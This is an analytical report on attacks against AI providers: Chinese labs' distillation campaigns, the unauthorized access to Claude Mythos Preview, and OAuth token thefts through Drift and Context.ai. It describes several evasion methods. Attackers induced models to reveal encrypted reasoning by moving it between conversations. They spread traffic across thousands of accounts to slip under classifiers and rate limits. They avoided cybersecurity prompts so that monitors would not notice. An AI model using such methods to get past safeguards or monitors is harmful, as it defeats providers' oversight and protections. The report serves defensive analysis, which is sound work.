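Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude, but did not serve Claude's answers to those users. Most of the replaying happened as a free trial was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to attract this traffic. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries between users and Claude. MiniMax set up its own reseller behind a shell company. The reseller sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's.

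The purchased transcripts are the hardest of these to prevent. The prompts may come from the intermediary's genuine customers, who send ordinary requests at an ordinary rate and give no sign of distillation. The provider would have to stop intermediaries from recording or reselling the answers, which it can forbid by contract but can't easily observe.

The campaign by Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, offers some evidence that safeguards work, though only for the model that has them. Zhipu first tried to copy cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model because they thought those models were less protected.

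### OpenAI's case in July

On 30 September, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign against its models. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), OpenAI traced the first activity to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, and by 28 July, when it shut the campaign down, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users.

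The operators wanted the reasoning the model produces before it answers. Providers usually show customers a summary of this reasoning and keep the full version encrypted. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators took protected reasoning out of its original conversation and induced the model to reveal it elsewhere, without breaking the encryption or entering a database.

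This is another confused deputy. The model was allowed to read the encrypted reasoning but the customer was not, so the customer got the model to read it. The encryption worked as designed, but OpenAI had not checked that each piece of reasoning came back in its original conversation. Johnson reports that OpenAI has fixed this and that, according to OpenAI, other companies' models have the same weakness. Anthropic describes Moonshot and DeepSeek using a similar method on Claude.

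OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot. It published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson it was withholding further details for security reasons. Anthropic's account of Moonshot makes the claim more plausible, but it concerns Anthropic's own systems, so it can't confirm who was behind the accounts at OpenAI.

### Finding accounts that belong together

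The averages below come from the totals that Anthropic and OpenAI gave. Most of those totals are rounded, and the calculation treats every account as active for the whole period.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest days | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 860 |
| Zhipu's collection of reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | About 280 |
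| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 | About 13 |
| Moonshot's forwarded requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | About 6 |
| The campaign against OpenAI | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

Even at the peak of Alibaba's campaign, the average account sent fewer than one request a minute. A gateway that counts each account's requests separately would probably not have blocked most of the accounts.

Providers therefore look for accounts that act together. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar traffic at coordinated times. It also compares prompts, because one request for a careful data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Network addresses and request metadata can then help identify the organisation. Anthropic says it used such metadata to trace accounts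 to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that in Moonshot's case the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Resellers make this harder by mixing distillation with other customers' requests. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Banning them individually achieves little. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, notes that replacements appeared within hours. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a network and act against all its accounts together. OpenAI does much the same. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, says that OpenAI has banned thousands of linked accounts a week, and tens of thousands in some weeks.

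A provider that links accounts and treats every shared feature as proof of coordination will ban genuine customers in groups. A university's students may share a network address, for example, and a consultancy may run the same prompt for many clients. It makes more sense to require several independent links before a ban, and to ask for proof of identity when the evidence is weaker. Linking accounts also requires keeping records of customers' behaviour and sometimes reading what they wrote, which some legitimate customers will dislike.

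### Making accounts more expensive

In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which fraudulent applicants had used most. It has since begun to require proof of identity when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts whose holders don't provide it.

A formula helps explain why these checks and per-account limits work better together. If a distiller needs *N* exchanges, each account supplies *k* before it reaches a limit or a ban, and a new account costs *a* dollars, the accounts cost *aN*/*k* dollars in total. The prices in this table are invented, but *N* is the February total.

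| Cost of one account | Exchanges before a ban | Accounts needed | Total cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 690 | 24,000 | $48,000 |
| $50 | 690 | 24,000 | $1.2 million |
| $2 | 70 | 236,000 | $473,000 |
| $50 | 70 | 236,000 | $11.8 million |

A large lab could easily afford $48,000, but at $11.8 million it might prefer to hire people to write the training data. An average Alibaba account sent roughly seventy exchanges in two hours at its peak, and Anthropic has banned some accounts within two hours of an attack, according to 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Banning every account that quickly would be much harder.

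Stricter checks also deter honest customers. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, described a trade-off between preventing misuse and making a product easy to use. A student who wants to try an API for an hour may give up if the provider asks for a passport. Checks that begin only after suspicious activity spare most people this, but they give a distiller some time to copy the model. They also miss a thief using a key stolen from a company that has already passed them.

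### Preserved thinking

Anthropic has also made Claude's reasoning harder to copy. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the reasoning reaches the client as an encrypted "thinking block". The client can't read the block, but returns it with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. The client also sends the earlier messages, the list of tools and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

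Distillers had been editing this earlier material to make Claude print its reasoning. The API now compares it with what the client originally sent and returns an error if anything has changed. Developers can instead have the API remove the affected blocks, so that the request succeeds but Claude continues without its earlier reasoning.

On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there. The exemption protects established developers, whose software might otherwise have stopped working, but it also makes old accounts more valuable to distillers.

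On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, a thinking block also works only for the account that created it or a linked account in the same organisation. Like an access token tied to a private key, a copied block is useless to anyone else. A distiller can't move saved blocks to a new account after a ban, and a customer who accidentally publishes a transcript doesn't expose the reasoning inside it.

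OpenAI has a comparable rule. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that OpenAI's API automatically removes the later reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. OpenAI also scans the data its models send to outside tools, in case a model has copied its reasoning there. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. 新智元 says that OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. Human attackers with months to experiment may find methods that those models did not try.

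### Classifiers and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic uses a classifier, a model that sorts requests into categories, to distinguish ordinary use from attempted extraction. It works in two stages and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, according to 许. Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits.

Even with a false positive rate below 0.1%, most of the requests a classifier blocks could be legitimate, because extraction attempts may be even rarer than false positives. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are extraction attempts and the classifier catches them all. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also block about 1,000 legitimate requests, which is more than 90% of all the requests it blocked. The true rate may be much lower than 0.1%, but a single blocked request is still weak evidence against a customer. Fifty from the same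 account, or from accounts that share a payment card, are much stronger evidence. The false positive rate also doesn't measure how many attempts the classifier misses.

Blocked requests used to be free, so distillers could experiment without paying. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. On 24 September, Anthropic resumed charging for blocked requests, but only where the safeguard's false positive rate is below 0.1%. At five cents per request, the lab's experiment would have cost about $600. That is too little to deter a large company, so the stricter usage limits probably matter more than the charge.

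### What the October results measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that these methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) says the reduction was measured in reasoning tokens, so it doesn't show that distillers send 90% fewer requests or collect 90% fewer final answers. The result also depends on campaigns that Anthropic can detect. If a distiller found a method that was harder to detect, the data it collected wouldn't be counted, and the reduction would look larger than it was.

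The range is also wide, from 1% to 10% of what a distiller collected before. For a campaign the size of Alibaba's, the same proportions would leave the distiller with the reasoning from between 1.5 million and 15 million exchanges. The higher figure is close to the total for all three labs in February.

Anthropic also measured how much more a model learns from another model's full reasoning than from summaries of it. 许 reports that a model trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, a difference of 43 problems. O'Shei reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on cybersecurity tasks and also found that models learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries.

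These experiments are a good reason to hide the reasoning, but 71.8% is still a high score, so a distiller who gets only summaries and answers may learn a lot. The gain depends on the student model's score before training, since reaching 71.8% would be a large improvement from 40% but a small one from 70%. The test also covers only programming and one way of using the data.

### The cost to legitimate developers

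Many developers have good reasons to edit a conversation. They may need to replace old messages with a summary when a conversation no longer fits into the model's input, or give an agent a new tool halfway through a task. Under preserved thinking, these edits can cause errors. Anthropic warns that removing the thinking blocks instead can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude produces, which the customer pays for. Anthropic has added ways to shorten a conversation and change tools, but developers have to rewrite their software to use them.

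When a classifier flags a legitimate request by mistake, the customer now pays for it but gets nothing useful. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a company sending 100,000 requests a day would lose up to 100 of them.

O'Shei objects to hiding the reasoning at all, arguing that users pay for those tokens and need them to follow what an agent is doing. A model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone who notices in time can stop the agent before it deletes a database. The objection is serious for companies that let agents act unsupervised, because a summary may leave out the step that would have alarmed them. Providers could offer full reasoning to verified customers who need it for monitoring, although those accounts would then be especially attractive to distillers.

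Anthropic has reportedly given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. Distillers are paying customers, so a provider that ignores distillation keeps their income and saves money on defences. Anthropic wants other developers to adopt similar measures, because distillers can otherwise move to a less protected model, as Zhipu did.

### Is distillation theft?

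The dispute is about how companies distil models, not about distillation itself. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, distinguishes between authorised and adversarial distillation and does not want to discourage legitimate uses. The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September also called the technique legitimate, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. They objected to false accounts, hidden traffic and evasion of the providers' controls.

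It is less clear whether the result counts as theft of a trade secret. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, points out that the owner of a trade secret must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret, while anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The best counterargument is that thousands of coordinated accounts can learn more about a model than a normal customer could, although a legitimate user could have received any one of those answers.

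LawAI thinks the trade-secret case would be different if distillers had obtained full, non-public reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI now say happened. Encrypting the reasoning and binding it to a conversation would also help the companies show that they tried to protect it. A court might therefore reasonably treat a campaign that extracted hidden reasoning differently from one that collected only visible answers. Whatever a court decides about trade secrets, opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud, and breaking the terms of service may be a breach of contract.

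The public record of these cases contains little from the accused companies. Neither of Anthropic's reports includes a response from the labs. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. The accusers describe their evidence but have not published the logs behind it, so outsiders can't check most of the attributions. Several American companies and agencies name the same labs, which makes it unlikely that the accusations are entirely mistaken, but they also share information with one another, so their accounts are not entirely independent.

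### How much does it help?

In the September advisory, the US agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In February, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek before US lawmakers of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers make a lasting gain from each generation of American models they distil, and that this is especially dangerous now that AI is starting to speed up AI research.

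Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* is more sceptical. It argues that the number of exchanges is a crude measure of their effect, because adding another model's answers to a training set is difficult and sometimes makes the model being trained worse. A lab has to find out which answers help, in what proportion and at what stage of training. The article therefore attributes Chinese labs' success with distilled data partly to their own research.

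Both can be true. The SWE-bench result suggests that a skilled team can gain a lot from another model's reasoning, and a lab would hardly pay for 151 million exchanges if they were worthless. But Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, so not all its traffic went into training data, and the total doesn't show how much of Qwen's ability came from Claude. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which only the labs can do.

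Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with these labs. It also supports limits on selling advanced chips to China, and argues that the labs' rapid progress does not show that the limits have failed, because much of that progress came from American models. If Anthropic is right and the new defences hold, the labs should fall further behind over the next year or two. This would be an imperfect test, since the supply of chips and the labs' own discoveries will also change over that period.

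The safety argument against distillation applies even if distillation isn't the main source of Chinese progress. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cybersecurity work even if the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. It also found that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The new developer can add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights without them, anyone can run the model on their own computer, where no provider can revoke a key or close an account.

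## Access for partners: the Claude Mythos Preview breach

Unlike people who copy a model through false accounts, a contractor who evaluates models has a genuine account, which may give access to models that customers can't buy. In April 2026, a group of hobbyists reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's account. Anthropic had withheld the model from the public because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

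### How the group got in

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April as part of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations time to find and fix their own flaws before attackers had a comparable model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists Apple, Amazon, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Nvidia as partners, along with about 40 other organisations. The US Treasury was still asking for access two weeks after the announcement.

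Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. The forum was a channel on the chat service Discord, where members looked for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search public websites.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces Bloomberg's description of how the group gained access. One member of the group had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that evaluated the models. The group then guessed where Mythos Preview was from the format Anthropic had used for its other models. According to Bloomberg's source, that format had leaked in a breach at Mercor.

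Mercor recruits people to produce and check training data for AI companies. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a group called Lapsus$ used the March compromise of LiteLLM to break into Mercor's systems and allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Several class actions followed, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor.

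The malicious LiteLLM packages appeared on 24 March, two weeks before the Glasswing announcement. Anthropic could have changed its naming format in that time, but the members were practised at finding such details and might have worked out the new one.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a third-party vendor's environment. It had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had gone beyond that environment, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach*. Anthropic's statement confirms only that it was investigating, although many headlines presented the access as confirmed.

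| Claim | Evidence | Anthropic's April statement |
|---|---|---|
| The group used Mythos Preview | Bloomberg's source, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration | Anthropic was investigating |
| It got in through a vendor's environment | Bloomberg's source | Anthropic was investigating, and had no evidence of wider access |
| It guessed the model's location | Bloomberg's source | Not mentioned |
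| The Mercor breach revealed the format | Bloomberg's source | Not mentioned |
| It could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's source | Not mentioned |

Most of the detail therefore comes from one unnamed person. Bloomberg's wording implies that this person was the contractor. The contractor would have known how the group got in, but would also have had a reason to present the breach as harmless. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access that day, but it can't show when the access began or everything the group had done with it.

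Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* adds, also citing unnamed sources, that the activity involved an outside development platform, not the API that ordinary customers use. If so, the vendor's platform may have had weaker checks than the public API.

#### Conflicting dates

Anthropic has not said when the access took place, according to Techopedia. Bloomberg and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* date it to the day of the Glasswing announcement. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* gives the launch date as 10 April. Schappert's (2026) *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking* says the group got in on the day of the model's debut, but places the debut in February. February is almost certainly a mistake, since CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos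 AI model* and other reports date the release to April.

It is also unclear when the access ended. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group still had access, but it relied on Bloomberg's story from two days earlier. *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (AI Pulse, 2026), a short summary of a June article in The Verge, says that the group lost access after two weeks. Two weeks from 7 April is 21 April, the day Bloomberg published its story. If that is right, Anthropic may well have learned of the group from reporters rather than from its own monitoring.

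#### The later suspicion about China

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had, but he was guessing. In June, Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that, according to Anthropic, the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations. The suspicion also concerned a way around the safeguards on a later model, so it is not evidence about the Discord group.

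### The missing check

Going by Bloomberg's report, authentication worked but authorisation failed. The contractor had a genuine account and was willing to use it for the group, but permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's models should not have covered Mythos Preview. The server at the model's address should have checked for a separate permission and refused the request without it.

Shane Fry of RunSafe Security gave a slightly different version in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, saying that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name". Many APIs use one address for all models and read the model's name from the request. The flaw would be the same in either version, and it resembles the law firm example, in which a client changes contract number 4,071 to 4,072.

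But Anthropic may have checked the request and approved it. The vendor might have been entitled to use Mythos Preview for its work, through one credential that everyone in its environment shared. Anthropic's server would then have accepted the request as coming from an approved vendor, and the vendor would have had to decide which of its workers could use the model. Anthropic has not said whether this happened. In both cases, a permission that named the individual as well as the model would have kept the contractor out, unless the contractor was assigned to Mythos Preview. Anthropic owned the model, so it was in the best position to require such a permission.

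If the group could also use other unreleased models, as Bloomberg's source claimed, the problem was probably wider than one wrong setting on launch day. The vendor's environment may have given every worker access to everything in it.

Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture". That is a fair criticism of a rule that exists only in a contract. A server can enforce the rule in software by refusing unauthorised requests, and this enforcement seems to have been missing. One commenter on Slashdot asked how much effort a few more access rules could have taken in a project of this size. They would probably have taken very little compared with selecting some 50 partners.

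### Why an unpublished address is not an access control

An address is meant to help people find something. It appears in browser histories, logs, documentation and code, and anyone who learns it can pass it on. The owner can't tell who knows it and can't take it away from one person without changing it for everyone.

Addresses that follow a pattern are also easy to guess. If a company builds them from 50 plausible model names, 20 version labels and five endings, a program that tried one address a second would get through all 5,000 combinations in 83 minutes. Someone who had seen a few real addresses might need only a few dozen attempts.

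A long random address would defeat guessing, but it could still leak, and most software doesn't treat addresses as secrets.

Keeping a server's address private is worth doing because fewer strangers will try it, but the server still has to be safe when everyone knows the address. It was realistic to expect that the address would become known in the case of Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune first reported the model's existence after finding details in a publicly accessible database.

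### A safer design for partner access

Suppose a developer hires a firm with 30 testers to evaluate its models, and five of them need to use a restricted one.

A tester first signs in through the firm's own identity system, which sends the developer a signed statement of who the tester is. The developer has no extra password to manage, and a tester who leaves the firm loses access as soon as the firm closes the account. The developer should also keep its own list of the 30 testers' names, so that an intruder in the firm's identity system can't gain access by adding a fake tester.

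The sign-in should require a phishing-resistant second factor, such as a passkey or a hardware security key. The device signs a message that includes the real site's address, so a fake site can't use the signature to log in. This protects honest testers from outsiders, but it doesn't stop a tester from signing in and letting friends use the session.

The developer then checks the tester's permission for the model named in the request. Each permission should cover one person, one model and one project, and the server should refuse everything else. A new model is closed to all 30 testers until somebody opens it to the five. If the developer gave permission to a group called "evaluators", all 30 could use each new model as soon as it went live. A rule like that would explain how the Discord group got in on the first day.

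The firm should have an environment separate from those of other vendors and connected only to the models it is testing. Someone who finds another model's address then can't reach that model from there, even if the permissions list has a mistake. The developer has to maintain one more system for every vendor, and a small developer may prefer to hire fewer vendors.

Each permission should expire when the contract ends, unless a named employee of the developer renews it. Bloomberg's description does not make clear whether the contractor's work had ended, and Breached.company says only that the credentials "still functioned". Automatic expiry would have made that question less important, and it would also have helped with the inactive account at Comet.

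Finally, someone has to review how testers use the models. Bloomberg's source said that the group built simple websites and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice. A monitor that looked only for dangerous requests would have missed this. Checking each day's users of the restricted model against the five people assigned to it would catch an unassigned user, whatever they typed. The developer could also list decoy models under guessable names to catch intruders, just as decoy credentials catch key thieves.

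The table assumes that Bloomberg's source was right and that the contractor was not assigned to Mythos Preview.

| Control | Would it have kept the group out? |
|---|---|
| Sign-in through the vendor | No, because the contractor's account was genuine |
| Phishing-resistant second factor | No, because the contractor took part willingly |
| Permission for each person and model | Yes |
| Separate vendor environment | Yes, unless the vendor's other staff needed Mythos Preview there |
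| Expiry with the contract | Only if the contract had ended |
| Daily activity review | No, but it could have ended the access within about a day |

An assigned tester could still share access with friends, and the best protection against that is a short list of testers. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access to Mythos Preview, which made a leak almost inevitable. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of sharing access in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.1%, the chance is 86% for 2,000 people but 22% for 250 (five at each of 50 organisations). The reported leak came from a vendor, not a Glasswing partner, so it doesn't prove Lindner right, but the same calculation applies to vendors.

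### Checking identity before granting access

Besides these controls, developers need a way to decide which people and organisations to approve. AI companies have borrowed banking's know-your-customer check, which verifies the real-world identity of a person or organisation before granting access. In tiered access, the result determines which abilities a customer can use. Anthropic also uses identity checks against distillers.

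Anthropic now offers the same model in two tiers with different safeguards. Fable 5.2 is open to the public, while Mythos 5.2 is limited to approved applicants from organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 for some of its advanced models and API features. A representative had to submit a government identity document from a supported country, and one document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Someone who wanted to verify 100 organisations at once would therefore have needed documents from 100 people.

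For security work, OpenAI launched a separate programme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At launch, individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI's restricted security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, followed about a week after Mythos Preview (Tech Brew, 2026). Letting individuals apply is useful because many people who find software flaws work alone, but it gives OpenAI many more applicants to assess than Anthropic had when it chose the Glasswing partners.

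An identity check would probably not have kept the Discord group out. The contractor was a real person who had done evaluation work, and would have been a plausible applicant. A check can't establish whom applicants will later let in. It may still deter some of them from sharing access, because users who have given their real names have more to lose. Bloomberg's source asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal.

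### What the checks cost

#### Privacy

Identity checks create a collection of documents that someone can steal. Mercor, for example, allegedly lost the details of people who had only wanted work. A provider can reduce the risk by having a specialist company inspect each document, then keeping the result and deleting the image, but it then has to trust another vendor's security.

Monitoring approved users also means keeping some of what they write. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days with Fable to study attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company says this carries "real costs" with customers. A law firm or hospital, for example, may have promised its clients that no supplier would store their information.

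In September, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, according to *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026). Zero data retention generally means that the provider doesn't keep prompts and answers after processing them. This is a better compromise for customers with confidential data. But an automated monitor has to recognise misuse as it happens, because investigators who later learn of a new technique can't search past conversations for it.

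#### Nationality

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Nolan, citing a source familiar with Anthropic, reports that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

Vetting a company doesn't establish the citizenship of each employee who uses its account. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality, and it said the affected commercial model had reached hundreds of millions of people. Collecting this information in advance would have seriously intruded on all of them. Because Anthropic lacked this information, legitimate defenders also lost access to the models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes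 frustration across the cybersecurity industry. Access returned on 1 July, according to an October analysis by the legal publication Lawfare.

Governments might argue that users of the most dangerous models should have to prove their nationality, as some workers on military technology do. That would be practical for a few thousand approved users of Mythos. It would be much harder to justify for a model like Fable, whose safeguards are meant to make it suitable for the public.

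#### Small defenders

Glasswing began with some of the richest companies in the world, which made sense because a flaw in Microsoft's or Apple's software can affect a billion people. But those companies also depend on free software maintained by a few volunteers, who may have no registered company, security department or time for a long application. A known open-source foundation could vouch for these volunteers, so the model's provider would not have to investigate each one.

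Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had a related problem when it investigated an intrusion into its own systems. It said that safety restrictions on commercial models blocked its forensic work, so it used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Investigators have to examine the attacker's code and commands, and a safeguard may not be able to distinguish a defender from an attacker from that material alone.

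This is one company's account, and Hugging Face has an interest in promoting open-weight models because it distributes them. It is still strong evidence against relying on restrictions alone. In this case, the restrictions delayed the defender, while an attacker could have downloaded the same open-weight model. Restrictions are more useful when the restricted model is much more capable than any downloadable model, as Anthropic believed Mythos Preview was in April.

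Providers could solve much of the problem by verifying incident-response teams before they need help. A verified team could then switch on wider access for a few days, and the provider could later review how the team used it. A company that might need this access should apply before an intrusion, and keep an open-weight model ready on its own computers in case the provider refuses or withdraws it.

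## Reading live data during use: Drift, Vercel and EchoLeak

An employee can connect an AI service to the company's email in a few clicks, without the weeks of vetting a contractor might get. The service can then read that email at any time, and so can anyone who breaks into the service. Thieves copied data from hundreds of companies this way in August 2025, and a similar breach reached Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, in the spring of 2026.

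Even if no thief breaks into the service, an assistant with wide access can show one employee another's files, and it may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in an email.

### How a user hands over access

Suppose a lawyer wants an AI assistant to search their work email, which the firm hosts with Google. The assistant gets access through the form of OAuth that most people have seen, in which the user approves a request on a consent page.

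1. The assistant sends the lawyer's browser to Google's authorisation server, along with its own identifier and the scopes it wants, such as reading email.
2. The lawyer logs in at Google and sees a page listing those permissions. The assistant never receives the password.
3. If the lawyer agrees, Google sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code.
4. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
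5. It attaches the access token to each request for email.
6. When the access token expires, often after an hour, the assistant uses the refresh token to get another. The lawyer doesn't have to be there.

A stolen refresh token is worse than a stolen access token because it can last for months, and the thief can use it to get new access tokens until somebody revokes it. Many authorisation servers also require the assistant's client secret for this exchange, but an intruder inside the assistant's systems may well find both. The lawyer's second login step doesn't stop a thief who has the tokens.

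The assistant's maker also stores tokens for every other customer. If 500 firms have connected their email, one intrusion may expose all 500 accounts.

### Drift: one chatbot and hundreds of customers

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It belongs to Salesloft, a sales-software company. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases.

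According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code and added a guest user. The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connections. In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into GitHub or why the tokens were in that cloud environment. A service that works while its users are away has to keep refresh tokens somewhere, so why they were there matters less than whether an intruder who got into one system could read all of them.

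*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The thieves exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth breach via Drift AI* (2025) reports Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

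Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed account by a victim. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent parts of the next few days learning how the support system worked. On 17 August, the intruder copied the text of the company's support cases in 3 minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs.

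Customers sometimes paste credentials into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and found no sign of misuse. The intruder had been checking stolen tokens with TruffleHog, a scanner that defenders also use.

#### What would have stopped it

Salesforce checked that each token was valid and that Drift was allowed to read the data, but it did not restrict Cloudflare's Drift connection to the IP addresses Drift used. Those addresses were known, and Salesloft later told customers to treat a successful connection from any other address as suspect. An allowlist would have blocked the logins that Cloudflare recorded. The intruder could still have tried to send requests from inside Drift's own cloud environment, but Salesloft would have had a better chance of noticing.

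Narrower permissions would also have helped. Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which did not obviously require permission to export every old support case. Cloudflare now recommends that companies give each connected service the least access it needs, restrict which network addresses it can use and watch for large exports. The export took less than four minutes, too little time for an alert to save the data, but Cloudflare would have had four and a half days to respond to an alert on the first login from an unfamiliar address.

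Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, three days before they notified Cloudflare. But the intruder had also stolen Drift Email tokens and used them on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked those tokens too. After a breach like this, the service should revoke all its stored tokens on the first day, without waiting for evidence that a thief has used each kind.

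Revoking access was easier with OAuth than with API keys. Salesloft could invalidate the affected OAuth tokens centrally by replacing its own client keys, but customers who had connected Drift with an API key had to revoke it themselves at the company that issued it. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September. Connections to other companies' services were restored more gradually.

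### Vercel: one employee's consent

In June 2025, Context.ai launched an "AI Office Suite" whose AI agents could write documents and act in a user's other applications. In March 2026, the company found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It hired CrowdStrike to investigate, warned one customer and shut the product down.

Context.ai's *Security Update* (19 April 2026) says that the intruder probably also stole some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings appear to have permitted.

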